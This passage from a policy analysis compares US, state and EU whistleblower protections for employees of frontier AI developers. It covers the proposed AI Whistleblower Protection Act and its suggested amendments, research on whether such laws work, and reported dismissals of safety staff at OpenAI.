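US securities law protects whistleblowers for a different reason, to stop companies from deceiving investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of companies with publicly traded shares. They may report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, another kind of fraud listed in the act, or a violation of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They may report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of a public company's contractors. Staff at Google and Meta have had the act's protection for years. Anthropic's staff gained it when the company went public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

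The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report suspected securities violations to the SEC. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that an employee who tells only a manager does not qualify. The Act can also cover employees of private companies, because those companies sell shares to investors too. Luskin contrasts both laws with SB 53 and notes that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation has no monetary threshold.

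Neither law covers a disclosure just because it concerns danger to the public. Fraud usually requires a false or misleading statement about something material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose the developer tells shareholders that it tests every model for biological risks before release. If it skipped the test, the statement was false, and all three people could reasonably think that investors would care. If the company had never mentioned the test to investors, directly or through its published framework, they would have little to report under these laws.

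The experiment shows this limit more clearly, because the company has said nothing about it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main ban on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. An employee might still argue that the company broke a separate SEC rule by leaving a serious risk out of its annual report. But the employee would need to know what the company had to disclose, which is a lot to expect of a training engineer.

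Materiality also depends on how much a harm matters to investors, and a danger that is enormous for the public can be modest for shareholders. Suppose the experiment has a 1% chance of costing the company $20 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, or 0.02% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. The same accident might kill hundreds of people, but their deaths would affect materiality only through the lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation that might follow. A court would not decide materiality by this arithmetic alone.

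### The example under each law

The table shows which of the two facts each person could report with protection in 2028, when all of these duties will be in force. Each person is assumed to work where the law applies, have good evidence and choose a permitted recipient.

| Law | Safety evaluator | Training engineer | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Test; experiment if the danger is catastrophic | Neither | Neither |
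| California, section 1102.5 | Test | Test | Neither |
| Illinois, SB 315 section 20 | Test; experiment if the danger is catastrophic | Neither | Neither |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Both | Both | Neither |
| New York, RAISE Act | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| New York, section 740 | Both | Both | Both |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Test; experiment doubtful | Test; experiment doubtful | Test; experiment doubtful |
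| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Test, if investors were misled | Test, if investors were misled | Unclear |
| Dodd-Frank Act (reports to the SEC) | Test, if investors were misled | Test, if investors were misled | Unclear |

### Lawful but dangerous work

Legislators have made frameworks binding, which closes much of the gap that the "Right to Warn" letter identified, at least for cases like the skipped test. In California, the engineer can safely report a skipped test even if it might have found nothing, but still cannot safely report the experiment, which might end in disaster.

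The gap also gives the developer some control over its employees' rights, because most of its staff can safely report less if it promises less. Suppose the company removes the biological-weapons test from its framework and publishes a justification, as the law requires. If nobody runs the test on the next model, the company has broken no promise, and the engineer who reports this can no longer point to a violation. The evaluator could still report the danger if it were catastrophic.

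Even the evaluator's protection has limits. A danger that threatened 30 people would not meet SB 53's threshold for casualties, however likely it was. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so an evaluator who thought that a lawful military use of a model could kill thousands would have no special protection for reporting that risk. Luskin objects that lawful federal activity can be deadly and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

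Luskin points to a possible fallback in California's common-law rule against firing someone for reasons that violate public policy. The rule can apply to AI employees even when SB 53's thresholds aren't met. But California courts require the policy to be based on a constitution, statute or regulation, and an engineer who reports a lawful experiment may not find one that applies.

### How California's rule became narrow

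Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for its special protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. According to a floor analysis by the California Legislature, the Assembly rewrote the bill on September 5, 2025. Governor Newsom signed it less than four weeks later. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. Their opposition alone does not show that any of them asked for the narrower eligibility, and Senator Wiener's office would not say who had wanted which late edits.

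Luskin calls the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and objects that they leave out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents, among others. These exclusions matter because engineers who run training and contractors who maintain the logs may be the only people who see that a safeguard was off. She also objects that an employee's concern should not have to result in a dramatic event before the law protects it. This objection is much weaker, because SB 53 covers staff who manage the *risk* of such events, and they can report a danger before anyone gets hurt.

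Legislators do not appear to have explained the narrow definition publicly, but there is a reasonable case for it. A report about lawful conduct depends on how dangerous that conduct is, and safety staff are usually best qualified to judge that. A training engineer who sees an alarming log may not know that another team has already isolated the model. If any of several thousand employees could report any experiment that worried them, an attorney general's office with few AI experts might miss the serious reports among the mistaken ones. Some employees facing dismissal for poor work might also present an ordinary dispute as a safety complaint. Section 1102.5 already protects anyone who reports a violation, so the special rule takes no existing right away from the engineer.

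The law already requires reasonable cause, which weakens the argument from expertise. An engineer who badly misread a log would still not qualify under a broader definition, and employees with good evidence are worth hearing whatever their job title. Illinois and New York let employees in every industry report specific dangers, whether or not safety is part of their job. The concern about secrets is more serious because a wider rule would let more people take confidential information outside the company, but SB 53 limits that risk by allowing outside reports only to government authorities.

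A narrow rule also leaves many employees unsure whether it covers them. Suppose the training engineer spends one afternoon a week checking whether models have tampered with their monitoring. That might make the engineer responsible for "addressing" the risk of a critical safety incident, or it might be a minor part of an ordinary engineering job. The company writes the job description, and the engineer may not know for sure whether the rule applies until a judge rules on their dismissal.

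## What would stronger protection add, and would it expose secrets?

A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, including the training engineer, regardless of their duties or the company's size. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it as S.1792 in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

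### What the bill would protect

The bill covers reports of security lapses that could let a thief or a foreign government obtain a state-of-the-art AI system, and reports of an "AI violation". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not require the danger to threaten a minimum number of people.

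California already protects an engineer who reports the skipped biological-weapons test, but not one who reports the experiment with the monitoring off. The federal bill would protect an engineer who reports the experiment if it posed a specific danger that the company had not dealt with properly. Skipping the test breaks only a state law, so for federal protection the engineer would have to connect it to such a danger or to a federal offence, such as misleading investors. An engineer in California could use both laws to report both facts. The federal bill would also let the independent contractor, who has no protection in California, safely report the experiment.

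As in California, employees would need a reasonable belief that the conduct qualified. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as acting in good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter.

They could report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has the power to deal with the problem. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation, but it does not protect disclosures to journalists.

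An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. The bill borrows its burden of proof from an aviation safety law. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

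This rule matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. In a dispute like this, the bill would put the heavier burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the records. However, the bill expressly applies this rule only to complaints to the Secretary and doesn't specify a standard for court cases.

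An employee who won their case would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. But like California's law, the bill would not stop an exit agreement from forbidding a former employee to criticize the company in a newspaper.

The bill borrows its procedure from the aviation law, which gives employees only 90 days to complain. The bill does not change that deadline. Its six-year limit applies to lawsuits, which an employee can bring only after complaining to the Secretary. An engineer who first saw a lawyer four months after losing the job might already be too late to complain.

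### The bill's progress in Congress

BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced. In a letter, 22 whistleblower and AI groups urged the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as legislation it must pass. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on December 8, but its announcement does not mention whistleblowers, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the amendment survived. Neither the amendment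 nor the original whistleblower bill had become law by then.

A rival draft, the Great American AI Act, would turn the leading state rules on retaliation into national standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. If those standards followed California's special rule for covered employees, most engineers would still have no protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

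### AIWI's proposed amendments

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an advocacy group, supports Grassley's bill but wants Congress to strengthen it. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes amendments to the bill, most with draft wording. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) is a more general guide for legislators.

Gitau and colleagues would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" so that the bill would protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The condition might also leave the earliest warnings unprotected, because an engineer who tells a manager about a danger on the day it appears does so before the company has had a chance to respond.

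The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so they overstate the problem when they write that the employee would have to establish both the danger and the poor response. The condition also has some purpose, because developers study dangerous models deliberately, and a danger that a team has found and contained is not misconduct. But a court could reach the same result without the condition by finding that a well-contained danger is no longer substantial.

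Another amendment would protect people who report breaches of state AI law, because the binding safety duties of US frontier developers come mainly from California, New York and Illinois. An engineer who works from Texas for a Californian developer may have no strong state protection and, without the amendment, would have no federal protection for reporting that the company broke a promise in its framework. Gitau and colleagues would also protect staff who help a coworker report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, such as one to delete a failed test from the records an auditor will inspect.

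Outside evaluators are harder to protect because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the protected person for their work, and METR accepts no payment from Anthropic. If a METR evaluator reported Anthropic to the government, the bill would stop METR from dismissing the evaluator but would not stop Anthropic from ending the evaluator's access. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. Under their proposal, the ban on retaliation would cover any company with contractual influence over that person's work.

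The early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are a good reason not to leave such gaps for the courts to fill. The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and Congress had to amend the law. Congress would also need to adapt the remedies for evaluators. Double back pay is worth nothing to someone the developer never paid, so a court would need the power to restore their access.

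Ganz and Koch want the law to protect *duty speech*, meaning disclosures that employees make as part of their normal work. Otherwise, the people most likely to find a danger could have the weakest claim to protection, because a company that dismissed a safety evaluator over a worrying report could argue that the report was routine work and not whistleblowing.

AIWI also wants courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise. California already has such a rule. The presumption could go too far if the law also protects reports that employees make as part of their jobs. An evaluator who files a protected report every week would always be within the 90 days, so the company would have to disprove retaliation whenever it disciplined the evaluator for poor performance. Congress could avoid this by applying the presumption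 only when an employee takes a concern beyond the person who usually receives it.

Several amendments deal with what employees stand to lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The bill does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares an employee has not yet earned. Suppose an engineer wins a case after losing a year's salary of $250,000 and shares worth $1 million. Doubling only the salary would give the engineer $500,000, less than half of the loss, while doubling both would give $2.5 million.

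Foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country. An engineer on an H-1B work visa normally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave, but the Secretary of Labor would have 180 days to decide the complaint. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing visa sponsorship in response to a protected report as retaliation. A worker who made a credible case could stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint was pending.

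They also want courts to be able to keep employees in their jobs during a case. The aviation procedure already lets the Labor Department order temporary reinstatement when it finds reasonable cause, but judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce those orders. Explicitly giving courts that power would settle the disagreement.

Under the proposal, a company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be $200 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. A manager who deliberately retaliated against an employee could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Most AI safety reports would concern such a danger, so the five-year maximum would usually apply, even if the manager made no threats and used no violence.

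### Financial rewards

All these remedies compensate people for retaliation, while a reward would pay them for the report itself. The SEC already rewards tips about financial wrongdoing. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money collected.

A large reward could make up for the end of a whistleblower's career in a way that legal protection cannot. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and no court can make the others hire someone known for reporting an employer. The prospect of a reward also encourages lawyers to take a case without charging in advance.

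The payment would have to be large, however. A 30% share of California's maximum fine of $1 million is $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. A 10% to 30% share of AIWI's proposed $200 million fine would be $20 million to $60 million.

Rewards based on fines have a more basic flaw in AI, because companies aren't fined for dangers that break no law. The engineer could earn a large reward for reporting false paperwork but nothing for reporting the experiment. Rewards might also tempt employees to let a violation grow, to copy more documents than they need, or to go to the government before the company has had a chance to fix the problem.

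The SEC's rules address the last of these risks. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report when it considers a reward. The rules also exclude most compliance staff and internal auditors from rewards unless an exception applies, since finding violations is their job. An AI programme that copied this exclusion might exclude safety evaluators, who often have the best information.

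Congress could instead create a fund that pays fixed sums for useful warnings, whether or not anyone broke the law. But officials would have to judge how useful each warning was. Gitau and colleagues suggest the more modest incentive of letting whistleblowers' shares vest early. Whistleblowers would then not have to stay silent while waiting for their shares, though this would help only employees who have shares.

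### The case against broad protection

An AI developer could make a strong argument against all of this, starting with the risk to its secrets. Under the bill, an employee could send information to any law enforcement agency, including one that knows nothing about AI and stores its files insecurely. A frightened engineer might send a model's full instructions for making a pathogen to a county sheriff, or a list of weaknesses in the company's network to any of the more than 500 members of Congress. An attacker would need to break into only one of those offices. The company could not safely dismiss the engineer, and no court could reliably retrieve every copy. An employee leaving for a rival could also take secrets while pretending to collect evidence.

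Each extension of the law adds people who could do this. Bommasani and colleagues point out that covering contractors and other third parties also costs more, because developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for them.

Mistaken reports could overwhelm the officials who receive them. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, and five of them know about a real danger and report it. If 3% of the others misread something and report that, officials receive about 60 mistaken reports, or 12 for every sound one. Employees would also have more reason to make self-interested claims, because a safety complaint could give someone facing dismissal the 90-day presumption and let a foreign employee stay in the country for two more years.

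Colleagues might also become less candid. Good safety work depends on people sharing half-formed worries, many of which turn out to be wrong. Fear of lawsuits already discourages engineers from writing their doubts down. If any message could also end up with a prosecutor, managers might show test results to fewer people, leaving fewer colleagues who could spot a mistake. This loss would be hard to measure because it would consist of things people never said.

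### Legal designs that limit the damage

American law already provides a way for employees to disclose a trade secret to the government without making it public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in court filings made under seal. The company can still sue anyone who passes the secret to a competitor.

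This immunity does not allow employees to break into restricted files. It also doesn't guarantee that a lawsuit will end quickly. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The court refused to dismiss the case at the start, because he had not yet shown that he met the conditions for immunity.

For AI, the larger gap is that the immunity covers only reports of a "violation of law". An engineer who used trade secrets to report the skipped test would probably have immunity, but one who used them to report the lawful experiment might not. Grassley's bill may not fill this gap, since it protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure. A company could argue that an employee who revealed trade secrets without immunity had acted unlawfully. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

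Another design deals with contracts that deter employees from reporting. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. KBR then added a statement to its confidentiality agreement that employees could report to federal agencies without permission. The rest of the agreement stayed in force, so the change exposed no secrets to competitors.

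In July 2024, whistleblowers used this rule in a complaint to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward for reporting. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

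Rule 21F-17 covers only reports to the SEC about securities law, so it would not apply to a clause that stopped an engineer from reporting a dangerous experiment to another agency. Gitau and colleagues want Grassley's bill to include a similar ban on such clauses. As written, the bill helps an employee who knows the clause is unenforceable and is willing to test it. The ban would make it illegal to use the clause, which would also help employees who believed it was enforceable.

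The EU protects secrets mainly by setting the order in which people may disclose them, with the public last. Under its Whistleblower Directive, the authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. The Directive shields whistleblowers from liability for revealing confidential information only if they had reasonable grounds to think that revealing it was necessary to expose the breach. An engineer could therefore report that a model had given usable instructions for a pathogen, but would usually have no good reason to include the instructions.

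Grassley's bill has no such necessity test. Adding one would answer much of the objection about secrets, especially if the law also named one secure office to receive dangerous technical details. The engineer could still tell a member of Congress that the danger existed.

False claims are easier to deal with. The Directive requires member states to punish people who knowingly make false reports, and lying to a US federal agency is already a crime. Grassley's bill doesn't protect an employee who makes an honest report without a reasonable basis, and it lets the employer prove that it had another reason for a dismissal. Officials would still have to sort through mistaken warnings from reasonable people.

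The effect on candour is less certain. Protection for internal reports should make people more willing to raise doubts with a manager, because they would risk less. But the possibility of outside reports may make them more careful about what they write. Keeping outside reports confidential reduces this caution, but there is no good basis for saying which effect would be larger at an AI company.

### Unhelpful officials, classified work and the press

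A protected report achieves little if the official who receives it cannot understand it. Ganz and Koch therefore want every agency that receives AI disclosures to have ready access to technical experts. Grassley's bill does not require this. It has the Labor Department investigate retaliation but makes no agency responsible for investigating the reported danger, and it sets no deadline for a reply. Even Europe's three-month deadline would be too long when a report concerns an experiment that lasts only a few weeks.

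AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This might help an engineer learn that an alarming log is harmless and avoid sending officials a mistaken report. But the experts can give only limited advice without seeing the log, and they cannot order the company to stop.

Giving classified material to someone without clearance is usually a crime, so a bill that protects only lawful disclosures would not cover that disclosure. An engineer who wanted to report a danger in a secret military project would have to find a cleared recipient, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Few of those recipients are likely to have experts who can judge an AI experiment. The government could also end the engineer's career by withdrawing their security clearance, a decision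 that courts rarely review. If the government had ordered the work, it might have its own reasons to keep the danger quiet.

AIWI's two documents disagree about whether to protect disclosures to the public. Ganz and Koch do not recommend it, because they consider such protection unprecedented in the United States. Gitau and colleagues recommend it if earlier reports brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the employee reasonably believes the danger is serious and imminent, or if using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would not protect public disclosures of classified information.

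The Whistleblower Protection Act already protects many disclosures to the press by federal employees, which weakens the objection that such protection lacks precedent. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights, holding that no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure. Private employees have no comparable general federal right.

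Congress would have to set careful conditions for protecting employees who go to the press. An employee who distrusts the government could easily convince themselves that reporting to it would be futile, and nobody can recall a dangerous method once a newspaper has printed it. Congress could protect employees who publicly disclose that a danger exists and that officials failed to act, but not the disclosure of technical details that would help an attacker. An engineer could then tell a reporter that a model had run for weeks with its monitoring off and that the authorities had not replied, but the reporter would have to decide whether to believe this without seeing the logs.

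## Do whistleblower protections work?

Whistleblower laws for AI rest on three assumptions: that employees know about dangers that outsiders miss, that legal protection makes employees more likely to report those dangers, and that it protects the people who report them from retaliation. Research on other industries supports the first assumption well. There is better evidence that paying whistleblowers increases reporting than that protecting them does. The third assumption is the weakest, because few people who complain of retaliation in the United States win a ruling.

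### What employees reveal

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Where the company had not revealed the fraud itself, employees exposed 17% of cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. Employees therefore exposed more cases than either auditors or the SEC, whose job was to look, but about five in six cases were exposed by someone other than an employee.

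Those shares cover only detected frauds. In a later study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same economists estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected. They based this on the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which forced its other clients to hire new auditors who had good reason to search the books. Nobody knows how many employees knew about the undetected frauds and kept quiet.

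Employees may matter more for exposing misconduct in AI than in finance. A large fraud eventually costs investors money, and they look for the cause. A skipped safety test may harm nobody for years, so outsiders have no reason to investigate.

The clearest AI example is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives. Citing the New York Times, they write that two employees warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would delay the models' release. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

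If this account is right, the employees identified a real weakness before any outsider could have, but telling the people with the power to fix it was not enough. The warning may look clearer in hindsight than it was, since executives at a fast-moving company probably hear many warnings and journalists later write about the ones that came true.

### Rewards, protection and the decision to report

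Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Health-care companies sell a great deal to the US government. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that cheats the government and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The prospect of a reward is a likely reason for the gap, though health care differs from other industries in other ways.

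In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of money by using differences in how much whistleblowers could expect to gain from lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Where the expected gain was greater, people filed more lawsuits, the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those two shares should have fallen.

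Rewards attract some useless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An office that can recognise serial complainants can cope with this, but honest, mistaken reports from sixty different engineers would take much more work to sort out.

There is less evidence on legal protection alone. *Whistleblower Protection* (Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants could break the rules, others could report them, and others decided whether to investigate. When participants could get protection just by claiming to believe something was wrong, they made more true reports and more false ones. Investigators then had less reason to take any report seriously, which weakened deterrence. These problems were smaller when protection required supporting facts.

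That result supports the "reasonable cause" standard in California's SB 53 over one that requires only good faith. However, it comes from a laboratory game with small stakes, where participants who make false reports do not have to work with their colleagues afterwards.

Reducing what workers lose if they are fired also seems to help. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers filed more workplace safety complaints when unemployment benefits became more generous. Those benefits would hardly matter to an engineer with a million dollars in unvested shares. For that engineer, the nearest equivalent is AIWI's proposal to let whistleblowers' shares vest early.

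### Whether companies behave better afterwards

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Jaron Wilde, 2017) examines companies whose employees had complained to the Labor Department of retaliation for reporting financial wrongdoing. After the complaints, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies that had faced no such complaint. The improvement lasted at least two years.

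The complaint may not have caused all of this improvement. Employees tend to complain when a company is behaving unusually badly, and some of those companies would have improved anyway. New managers or a worried auditor could also have caused the change.

*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) studies the federal reward programme that Congress created in 2010. The programme changed little for companies that already faced a similar risk of whistleblowing under state laws. Compared with those companies, the newly exposed ones became roughly 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. This supports the idea that companies behave better when their staff have more reason to report, even if nobody does.

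These studies concern conduct that was already illegal and that an investigator could prove from the accounts. An AI developer that learns someone might report a lawful experiment doesn't have to fear a fine. It may still want to avoid embarrassment, but none of the studies measures that effect.

### What happens to people who report

Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These were the employees' own accounts, and the sample includes only frauds that became public, so it leaves out people who reported quietly to a helpful manager.

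Surveys include some of those people but can also be unreliable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research organisation, found that 79% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Retaliation probably did not increase that much in three years, so the figures may partly reflect how the survey asked the question or whom it reached.

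Most federal whistleblower laws require employees seeking help to complain first to the Labor Department. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Richard Moberly (2007) examined the first three years of complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6% of the department's initial decisions and 6.5% of the appeals to its judges.

The department's statistics up to the early 2020s, which cover all the whistleblower laws it administers, show a similar pattern. It dismissed about half of the cases it completed and formally found for the employee in only 1% to 2%. A fifth to a quarter ended in a settlement. In most of the rest, the employee withdrew the complaint or took it to court.

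A success rate of 2% understates what employees get, because a company with a weak defence has good reason to settle before it loses. Some of the dismissed complaints were surely weak, too. But an employee who settles may still be out of a job, and the public may not learn what happened.

The process is also slow. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that investigations were taking about nine months on average, although the aviation law that Senator Grassley's AI bill draws on allows 60 days. If investigations still take nine months, the average complainant under the bill could go to court before the department reached a decision, but would then need to pay a lawyer or find one willing to wait for payment.

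### OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive

Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026) names the executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 as Ryan Beiermeister. She had opposed a version of ChatGPT that would produce erotica, according to radio station KFGO's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

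Both explanations could be partly true, since an employer may investigate a genuine complaint more eagerly when it concerns someone who has become inconvenient. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know when the complaint arrived, who decided to pursue it, and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing, but none of that is public.

California's general whistleblower law would not protect an objection to a lawful product. It could protect her for raising concerns about child safety if she reasonably believed the launch would break a law, such as one against sexual material involving minors. In that case, the state's 90-day presumption of retaliation would help her, because OpenAI dismissed her within weeks. SB 53 would probably not help, because its special protection covers concerns about catastrophic risks.

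### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dispute over Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang is closer to the purpose of AI whistleblower laws. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni helped with OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's part in the outside inquiry. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI until safety catches up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

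OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator. In a later statement, it referred to "a significant breach of trust" and said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

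The researchers' accounts are more specific, and each describes a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason the company gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
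| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it |

The joint letter also says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three also deny telling the technology news site The Information about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor.

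Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders OpenAI had invited to investigate the breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the suspected leak involved model designs, while Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

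Either could be a serious breach, because a rival could use a model's design and an attacker could use a plan of the infrastructure. OpenAI also had reason to worry about insiders, because the police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

But the use of disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak, because people also use them to keep ordinary conversations private. Once the messages are gone, both the company and the researchers may be unable to show whether they contained secrets.

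The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. Those are the right questions, but it would also help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for similar chats or for failing to give up access to an old inbox. If dozens of colleagues had done the same without punishment, OpenAI's stated reasons would look much weaker.

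OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. It fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he had sent the board a memo about the company's security. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* describes an interview in which he said the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. The immediate cause was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive information and that such sharing was normal at the time. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line in the document about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

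A broad confidentiality rule makes such disputes likely. If safety staff routinely discuss their work with outsiders, many will eventually share something the company could call confidential. The company can then choose whom to punish, and an employee who has annoyed management has reason to fear being chosen. This doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for annoying management.

### Which laws could protect the three researchers

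If OpenAI dismissed the researchers for what they told outside safety groups, whistleblower law probably doesn't protect them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said soon after the dismissals that California law generally protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes him as adding that the law "probably shouldn't" protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

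There is a good argument for that limit. A private group cannot make the company fix a danger, and its security may be poor. If any safety organisation counted as a proper recipient, an employee could hand a model's design to a friend at a think tank and claim protection.

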